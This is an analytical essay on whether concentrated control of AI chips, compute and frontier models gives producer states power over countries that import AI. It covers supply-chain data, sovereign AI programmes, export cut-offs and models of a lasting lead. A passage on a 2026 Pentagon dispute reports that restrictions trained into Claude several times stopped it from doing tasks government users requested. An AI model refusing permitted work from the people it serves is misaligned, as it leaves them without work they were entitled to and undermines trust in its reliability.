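# Control of AI production, dependence on imported AI, and national power

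## The claim and the terms it uses

A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for writing, programming, translating and planning. People and governments nearly everywhere else pay to use them. Political scientists, economists, ministries and the firms themselves disagree about how this trade will affect the relative power of countries.

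One view is that AI will become the main source of national power and that only a few states or firms will be able to produce the best AI. On this view, their lead will last, so every other country will have to buy from them the AI that runs its economy, government and armed forces. The buyers will have no good alternative if the producers change their terms or stop selling, so the producers will be able to influence what the buyers do.

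*Intelligence production* means making and supplying AI capability. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A *producer state* is a country whose firms build frontier models, in practice the United States and China. An *importing state* gets most of its advanced AI from foreign firms. *Middle powers*, such as Japan, France and India, have significant economic or military power but are not producer states.

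### Five premises

The view is a chain of separate propositions, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

1. AI becomes a main input to wealth, government and force. If it ends up mattering about as much as office software, a foreign monopoly over it would be an expense and little more.
2. Few actors can produce the best of it. Plenty of firms and universities can build weaker models, so the premise concerns the frontier only.
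3. Their lead lasts. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how it might: models go on needing colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI begins to speed up the making of better AI, so that the gap widens and middle powers never catch up.
4. Supplying AI gives the supplier power over the buyer. Sellers of most goods have little such power, because they need the customer's money as well.
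5. Buyers lack good substitutes, whether another foreign supplier, an older model, a free one or a system built at home. The relevant quantity is *vulnerability*: the loss a country still suffers after it has done all it can to replace a supply that was cut.

Concentrated production alone does not give a country the power to coerce others. The economist Allas (2026) points out in *AI and sovereignty* that Madagascar produces around 80 per cent of the world's natural vanilla. Madagascar could not use this to coerce anyone, because synthetic vanillin already provides most of the vanilla flavour that people consume, and no government needs vanilla.

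Many authors use "diffusion" for two processes that bear on different premises. The *spread of capability* is the arrival of a given level of AI capability in countries that were not the first to produce it. If this spread is quick, leads are short and substitutes are plentiful. *Adoption* is the use of AI across a country's firms, government and armed forces, and a country could be very good at it without producing any AI.

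### From chip to answer

AI production starts with chips. Firms, chiefly Nvidia of California, design processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, using circuit-printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes (Ereli, 2026, *The Compute Hierarchy*). Each of these stages is a *chokepoint*, a stage of supply controlled by so few actors that they can deny it to others. Cloud companies and AI firms then install the chips, tens of thousands at a time, in data centres that need large amounts of electricity and cooling water. Chips, data centres and power together make up *compute*.

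Training uses compute to produce a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. These numbers start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. The finished model is a file that is extremely expensive to make but almost free to copy.

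*Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. As a rough rule, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and inference takes two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a 1,000-token answer from it takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. Thirty billion such answers use as much computing as the training run, which is thirty answers per user for a service with a billion users. The producer pays for training once per model, but spending on inference grows with use. A country that runs models trained elsewhere avoids paying for training but still has to pay for inference.

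Most users never handle the weights at all. They send a request over the internet to a data centre, often in another country, and the answer comes back the same way. A country can therefore import AI at several points along the line:

| Stage | What the importing state gets | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Finished processors | Chip design, manufacture and the machines for it |
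| Data centre | A foreign cloud firm's facility on home soil | Ownership and operation, and often legal control |
| Training | The finished weights of a model | The staff, data and compute to make its successor |
| Inference | Answers over the internet | The model and the hardware it runs on |

### Renting, buying and downloading

Renting a service lets a country use the best models on sale without building anything, but the supplier can quickly end that access. In mid-2026 the American firm Anthropic extended its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The order covered Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic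 received it at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and complied by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models kept running. Fable 5 came back worldwide two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). The episode shows that a government can stop a rented service within hours. It is weak evidence about the damage a long stoppage would do, since this one was brief and customers could use other models.

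A country that rents AI from foreign providers is also partly subject to the laws of the providers' home countries. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says the legal and jurisdictional risk of relying on foreign cloud and AI providers is a growing reason for middle powers to want domestic compute and open models.

Buying chips is more like buying fighter jets. Allas gives the example of Britain's F-35s. Britain owns the aircraft and they have no literal off switch, but in a serious falling-out Washington could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would degrade over time. A state that owns chips likewise keeps them when relations sour, but it may lose access to the next generation and the supplier's support for the current one. The harm builds up over years, which gives the state time to look for alternatives.

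An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on sufficient hardware. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, which keep working whatever the publisher or its government later decides. The publisher controls only future releases. If it stops publishing, the importing state's model falls further behind the frontier each month. The state also needs compute to run the model, so relying on open weights often replaces dependence on an imported service with dependence on imported chips.

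Many commercial offers combine these kinds of import and call the result *sovereign AI*, the usual term for national programmes meant to give a country more control over the AI it uses. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that Stanford researchers found that such packages from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give countries more control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the same split in the US government's export programme. Foreign partners decide how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use, while the chips, models and cloud remain American in origin or under American control.

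### Two senses of national power

"National power" can mean the resources a country holds, such as output, technology and weapons. It can also mean the ability to get the outcomes a country wants, which includes getting other states to do what they otherwise would not. Countries with greater resources often fail to get the outcomes they want. The United States, for example, had far greater resources than North Vietnam but lost the war.

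In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed measuring a country's resources by multiplying its gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person, which is now a standard measure. Suppose two countries each produce $2 trillion a year, one with 50 million people and the other with 500 million. Income per person is $40,000 in the smaller country and $4,000 in the larger, so the smaller country scores ten times as high. Beckley argues that a populous poor country spends most of its output on feeding, governing and protecting its own people, which leaves little for contests abroad. For example, nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but lost to it repeatedly.

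The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so GDP growth counts twice. If AI raises output by 10 per cent in an importing state and 20 per cent in the producer state, and neither population changes, their scores rise by 21 and 44 per cent respectively. The ratio between the scores shifts by about 19 per cent in the producer's favour, so the importing state is richer than before but weaker relative to the producer.

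The arithmetic also leaves out the ability to get outcomes. A government that rents the AI its tax office uses may have more resources than ever and still be easier to pressure, because someone abroad can threaten to withdraw the service. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* recommends thinking of AI sovereignty as "agency", a country's ability to act on choices that serve its own interests, which also concerns outcomes.

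The British scholar Susan Strange added the idea of *structural power* in *States and Markets* (1988). Ereli summarizes it as the capacity to set the framework within which others must act. Strange located it in security, production, finance and knowledge. A state that dominates one of these can shape others' choices without giving them orders.

### Where the claim comes from

As late as November 2023, informed people doubted that anyone could control the supply of AI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) based *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND Corporation paper, on discussions with technologists, policymakers and scholars. They expected nations to rise or fall by how they managed AI. They also wrote that AI lacked the chokepoints of nuclear technology and that computing power was "widely available to companies large and small".

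Three months later, on 12 February 2024, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, gave the idea of owning production its slogan when he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "every country needs to own the production of their own intelligence". TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* quotes the passage at length, including his comparison with an industrial revolution that produces intelligence instead of energy or food. Nvidia's own account, Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, opens with a close paraphrase of the sentence. It also reports Huang's advice that a developing country build infrastructure, which he called "not that costly" and "not that hard", and put the nation's language and cultural data into its own large language model.

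Huang had a commercial interest in the advice because Nvidia sells the infrastructure. Its revenue from sovereign AI passed $30 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, more than triple the year before, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand*. That was about a seventh of its total revenue of $215.9 billion. Huang's interest does not make him wrong, but a country that followed his advice would own its data and model and still import the chips. By August 2026, Nvidia had retitled the blog post from *Every Country Needs Sovereign AI* to *Every Country Needs AI*. Huang resigned in November 2026.

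Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have put money into dedicated national compute.

Ereli gives the clearest recent statement of the claim. He argues that inequality in AI has moved from who can use the technology to who can produce it. A country's citizens may have AI while their government has no leverage over how firms build it, the terms of its use, or whether a foreign power can cut it off. He also treats compute as a fifth domain of structural power, on which Strange's original four increasingly depend. His evidence for concentration is solid. His account of China fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because he reports that Chinese firms, under American chip controls, reached performance comparable to the frontier at a fraction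 of Western training costs.

Allas denies the claim by rejecting its fifth premise. She argues that buyers can almost always find a near-substitute, produce the same thing a different way, use an older technology, or rebuild the industry at home. She cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade. On this view, sovereignty is a kind of insurance, and the useful question is how much to buy and for which uses. She concedes that some substitutes are slower and clumsier and that rebuilding takes years and is very expensive. That concession weakens her argument more for AI than for vanilla or potash, because a country that spent five years rebuilding would be chasing a product that had changed completely in the meantime.

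Other sceptics dispute different parts of the claim. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) accept that frontier development will stay concentrated but expect national competitiveness to depend as much on deploying AI widely as on building it. In his foreword, Blair attributes dependence to a different cause, saying that countries that cannot *use* the best tools will come to depend on those that can. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) ties national power to specialising in something that others cannot do without, which would give a supplier of parts some leverage over the AI producer.

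Winter-Levy, writing with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the answer depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the *frontier premium*, the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States has both the incentive and the capacity to restrict access, and the world divides into haves and have-nots. If the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best model can switch to the next best and lose little.

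## Who produces AI and who controls the producers

The claim that few actors can produce the best AI is the easiest of the five premises to check against numbers, and most of the numbers support it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects worldwide. The August 2026 update of the index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, reports that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. It attributes "virtually all" of the top-ranked models to companies in those two countries, a slightly weaker claim than an earlier count that attributed all of the top fifty to them.

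Both figures have limitations. The 90 per cent figure comes from a survey of computing clusters by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, data-centre capacity and training runs. Epoch published it in June 2025, so it is a year and a half old. The ranking comes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These votes measure which answers people like and are a poor guide to whether a model can finish a week of engineering work.

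A national total also hides the fact that different countries lead in different layers of AI production. The table lists the leaders in each layer and how long it would take to develop a substitute. The hardware estimates are for China, which has more money and motive to replace foreign suppliers than any other country, so others would probably need longer.

| Layer | Leaders | Latest share or gap | Time to build a substitute |
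|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All of the most advanced machines | China: after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all of the most advanced processors | China: still at half TSMC's transistor density in 2030 |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nvidia has 73 times Huawei's usable supply in 2026 | China: an 11-fold gap in 2028, still behind in 2030 |
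| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD and Amazon (US) | Huawei makes under 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute | China: three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US) | 71 per cent of world AI compute at the end of 2025 | About a year per 100 megawatts in China, given chips and power |
| Models | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (US), Moonshot and Alibaba (China) | Virtually all top-ranked models come from the two countries | Months for a weaker model |
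| Finance | American investors and cloud firms | $285.9 billion of US private AI investment in 2025 | No fixed time |

### Lithography, fabrication, memory and chip design

The best machines from the Dutch company ASML print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses the previous generation. It exposes each layer several times to get finer detail, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent of ASML's best machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Both manufacturers will improve, but Epoch expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's for the rest of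 the decade.

Memory is a tighter limit on China for now. A fast processor is little use if it has to wait for data, so manufacturers stack memory chips, place the stack beside the processor and connect the two with thousands of tiny wires. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is about two generations behind in this technology, called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use a slower kind of memory that suits only one stage of inference, and another third will depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 240,000 or so, 16 per cent of the total, will use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

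A count of chips understates the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Epoch adjusts for this by converting each company's output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, and Huawei's 1.5 million equal 880,000. Even at the edge of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice. However, Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's on memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than raw arithmetic speed for some inference.

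Importing states cannot turn to Huawei as an alternative to American suppliers. The company has put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A government that wants large numbers of advanced AI chips can choose among several American designers, but all are subject to American export law.

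### Data centres

A newer Epoch estimate uses customs records to trace AI chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced ones are packaged, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. By this estimate, the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, with its share rising to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips. All other countries together have the remaining 18 per cent or so of compute. That is nearly twice the share that the CNAS figure leaves them, perhaps because a survey of clusters misses smaller sites.

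Ordinary data-centre capacity is spread more evenly than AI chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put it at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and 2 in Latin America. Countries other than the United States and China have more than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity but a smaller share of its AI chips, so chips and money seem to limit them more than buildings do.

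Electricity supply can also limit AI production. China can add 100 megawatts in twelve months, but in Ireland data centres already used 22 per cent of national electricity in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that new data centres there must bring their own generation or storage. In West London, data centres helped to strain the grid so much that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

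Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. Nearly all the power that enters a server leaves it as heat, so they identified the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove. This gave 286 megawatts of computing equipment across four buildings. They then matched the date each building began operating with Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months from sale to installation, and estimated that the site has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

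The researchers' 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. The ratio between the two sites is about twice the ratio between the two countries' total compute, so it would be a misleading measure of national strength. It is more relevant to training, for which developers want very many chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a cost of $13.3 billion.

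### Models and money

The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, some 160 times the 100-billion-parameter example in the previous section. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the absence of Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories from the top seven is weak evidence that they use less computing.

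Costs have risen more slowly than computing because each operation gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a frontier training run costs $500 million today, one three years from now would cost between $4 billion and $21 billion. A one-off national project can therefore reach the frontier only briefly, unless the government multiplies its budget every year.

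South Korea shows that a rich middle power can quickly build a smaller model. The CNAS index lists A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom built in about four months on no more than 1,536 Nvidia chips. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion per token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-6 Astra took about 470 times as many. Countries other than the United States and China clearly have the skills to train a large model, but Korea lacked the scale and bought its chips from an American firm.

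AI spending is hard to compare across countries because the usual statistics count different things. The $285.9 billion of American private investment that Stanford's AI Index reports for 2025 covers investors' funding of AI companies. It leaves out what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on data centres from their own profits. That spending is larger, with AI capital expenditure worldwide approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Marciniak warns that mixing venture funding, corporate capital spending and public research budgets can make AI look more exceptional than it is. Still, few governments could compete on any of these measures. Outside the ten largest spenders, disclosed public investment in sovereign AI rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars per country.

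The same spending has left model developers dependent on a few cloud firms. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, although Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. A customer in Brazil may thus depend on a model developer, which depends on a cloud firm, which depends on Nvidia.

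Finance is also the layer most likely to change suddenly. Woodward and Rogoyski think few other industries would tolerate the ratio of debt to income at most frontier laboratories. Marciniak compares the AI boom with the American telecommunications boom, in which listed carriers' investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. Several carriers failed, but their cables remained useful for decades. AI chips lose their value much faster, so a similar crash would leave less for new entrants to buy cheaply and could well leave fewer producers than before.

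### Why the leaders still need foreign suppliers

The United States leads in chip design, data centres, models and finance, but could not make a frontier model alone. Its chip designers rely on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and memory largely from South Korea. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but nearly all of them still depend on packaging plants in Taiwan. A war or blockade there would cut off most of American firms' supply of new AI chips. Existing data centres would keep running, so growth would suffer first. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control the inputs to frontier AI.

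China's experience gives a rough idea of how far losing these suppliers would set a country back. China had a huge electronics industry, ample electricity and years of warning, but Huawei still relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The United States would start from a better position, with Micron's memory and some advanced fabrication at home, but it would need years to replace the rest.

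The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea may have less power over the United States than these dependences suggest. ASML's machines contain American light sources and German mirrors, so the Dutch monopoly depends on foreign suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. The United States has used such ties to get supplier countries to follow its export policy, most visibly when the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

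Premise 2 holds for the finished product, since firms in two countries build nearly all frontier models, but it is much weaker as a claim about independence. China has reached the frontier group with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a country's share of hardware is an imperfect guide to the quality of its models.

### Ownership, operation and jurisdiction

A country's or firm's "control" of AI can mean owning it, operating it or having legal jurisdiction over it. The owner, the operator and the state with jurisdiction are often three different parties. The owner can sell the system. The operator runs it from day to day, installs updates and decides which requests go through. The state can give the owner or operator legally binding orders.

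In Abu Dhabi, for example, the American firm Oracle operates the government's cloud. CNAS lists the emirate's Department of Government Enablement as the owner of the $3.54 billion project, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia processors. The local firm Core42 provides the underlying infrastructure. The data stays in the emirate under local jurisdiction, but Oracle must also obey American law. Chatham House notes that under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide access to data. The act also covers data that those companies hold abroad.

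The same split appears within producer states, between cloud firms and model developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses compute separately from who owns it, because companies such as Google divide their chips between their own models and outside customers. Epoch finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. A developer can therefore produce a frontier model without owning most of the machines it uses, and a large owner of compute need not produce one.

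### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a firm can refuse its own government. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept similar wording. The company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

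On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The supply-chain risk label also barred defence contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

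Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the department sent one letter under its own procurement statute and another under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

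The two courts reached opposite results. In August District Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation made under the first statute. She found that neither that law nor the Constitution allowed "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". A senior Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

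In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that limits a supplier openly builds into its own product can create a supply-chain risk. The 2018 act defines this as the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product so as to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and these had several times stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The company and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation that was under way. The majority reasoned that the department therefore could not be sure the model would work when needed. On free speech, the majority found that Anthropic had lost its place as a supplier because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

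Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

The result is mixed as a test of power. The department had the authority to expel Claude, but that authority did not get it a version of Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the department as a customer. The 180-day limit also suggests that the department thought it might need months to change systems, even though it was very well funded and had another American supplier ready.

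### Are the firms powers in their own right?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the largest technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital life. AI adds support for that argument. The five big cloud firms own on average about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute each, which is more than all of China owns. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls their influence "private governance". A provider sets the terms for what research customers may do, how long it keeps their data and when it can suspend an account. A customer who has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one provider finds it costly to leave. Marciniak sees the greatest danger where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can get them effectively reviewed.

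Those conditions fit many importing states' ministries better than the Pentagon. A small country that dislikes a model's built-in refusals can complain or switch, but it cannot threaten to cut the developer off from the developer's home market. Frontier firms make many decisions with international effects before any government intervenes, including which languages to support, when to release a model abroad and what it will refuse to do.

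Governments have more power than AI firms once they decide to act. Firms cannot move a data centre or its grid connection abroad, and they need their home country's courts, capital markets and export licences. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order against foreign access on the day it was issued, although it had just spent months resisting the Pentagon over contract terms. China has at least as much legal authority over its firms, since its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work.

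The evidence suggests that host governments have more control than firms over who may have the technology at all, which is the question that matters most to other countries. But American firms can sue, and Judge Lin's ruling shows that they can win. The government's power also depends partly on competition between firms. It was able to expel Anthropic partly because OpenAI was willing to take its place. If one firm had a long lead over the rest, expelling it would do the government far more harm.

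An importing state has to satisfy both the firm and its host government, whether American or Chinese, because an agreement with one does not settle what the other will allow. Foreigners also cannot count on a firm's principles to protect them from that government. For example, the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended despite serious consequences covered only Americans.

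## Whether an early lead in AI lasts or grows

Premise 3 is that other countries cannot both match today's frontier models within a year or two and then keep up. If they could, the concentration of production would matter much less. The weaker form of the premise is that producer states stay a fixed distance ahead, and the stronger form is that their lead grows until nobody else can close it, however much they spend.

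The two most explicit models of how an early lead could grow are Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, and Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for RAND. In both, a modest lead can turn into overwhelming economic dominance, depending on how fast followers copy the leader. Most of the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's simulations also depend on the assumption that a lead in AI helps the leader get further ahead, for which there is still little evidence.

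### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can meet this definition without using its advantage.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a short lead in AI could become a large lead in military technology. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, stealth and guided weapons destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems smarter than any scientist to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years in AI would be worth decades in weapons. If progress became explosive, he thought, a lead of months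 might be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of such views, places Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who think a temporary lead could become a durable one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that an early lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which still have to be built. A well-resourced state can also catch up without repeating the research by stealing a model's weights, which current cyber security cannot prevent. Theft would do little for most importing states, however, because they would still need the compute to run the model and the skill to improve it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes policymakers for often skipping this debate and assuming that a temporary advantage in speed will become permanent.

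### Growth that speeds up with size

Davidson asks whether a country could reach Bostrom's position peacefully, by outgrowing everyone else. In recent history, a leader growing at the same rate as its rivals could not do this. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow at 2 per cent a year, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can do, might change this. An economy cannot quickly turn its profits into more workers, but it could turn them into more chips and robots. These would do more work and pay for still more chips and robots, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

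Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast.

If two economies have outputs of 8 and 1, and k is 0.01, they start out growing at 8 per cent and 1 per cent per period. After ten periods the larger economy's output is 8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 and the smaller's is 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.11, so the ratio between them has risen from 8 to 36. After twelve periods the ratio is 176. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at 12.5 periods, so it can only describe growth before land, energy or materials run short.

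Davidson's argument depends on very fast growth, because a country's economy would eventually have to double every couple of years for it to end up with nearly all the world's output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade, self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. The first concerns trade. Being small does not by itself make a country grow slowly, because it can buy machines and ideas from around the world. The relevant comparison is therefore between trading blocs, not individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it formed a bloc of its own, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

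A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce 73 per cent of world output. The precedent is a poor guide, since Britain started from a tiny share, never came near half and later lost its lead to countries that had copied its methods. A bloc could more plausibly outgrow the rest, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

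The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson is not convinced, because an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss from ending trade. He supposes that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere while Americans worked out how to make ASML's chipmaking machines. The United States would still have more than half of the remaining output and could outgrow other countries from there. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separating to get better terms. But this reply assumes that the fast growth has already begun. China's experience with chips suggests that, at present speeds, replacing foreign suppliers takes many years.

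Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries can copy the leader. A country behind the frontier can adopt technologies without discovering them, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI seems especially easy to copy. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales, because American firms compete for foreign customers.

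Davidson also argues that AI would supply abundant thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. The most profitable arrangement might therefore be for an American model to instruct factory workers in an importing state such as Germany. The first advanced robots would then be made in Germany and build the next generation there. Who would keep the profits depends largely on how many AI firms compete for the business.

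In a published exchange about the essay, a critic replied that people leak secrets, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to understand a new machine, which would be obsolete by then. The critic added that leaks would fall once AIs did the research, because so few people would know the secrets that spies would have almost nobody to recruit. Davidson answered that those copying the technology would also have AI, and that products and publications probably spread more technology than spies do. He conceded that copying might not close a six-month lead during a very fast burst of progress.

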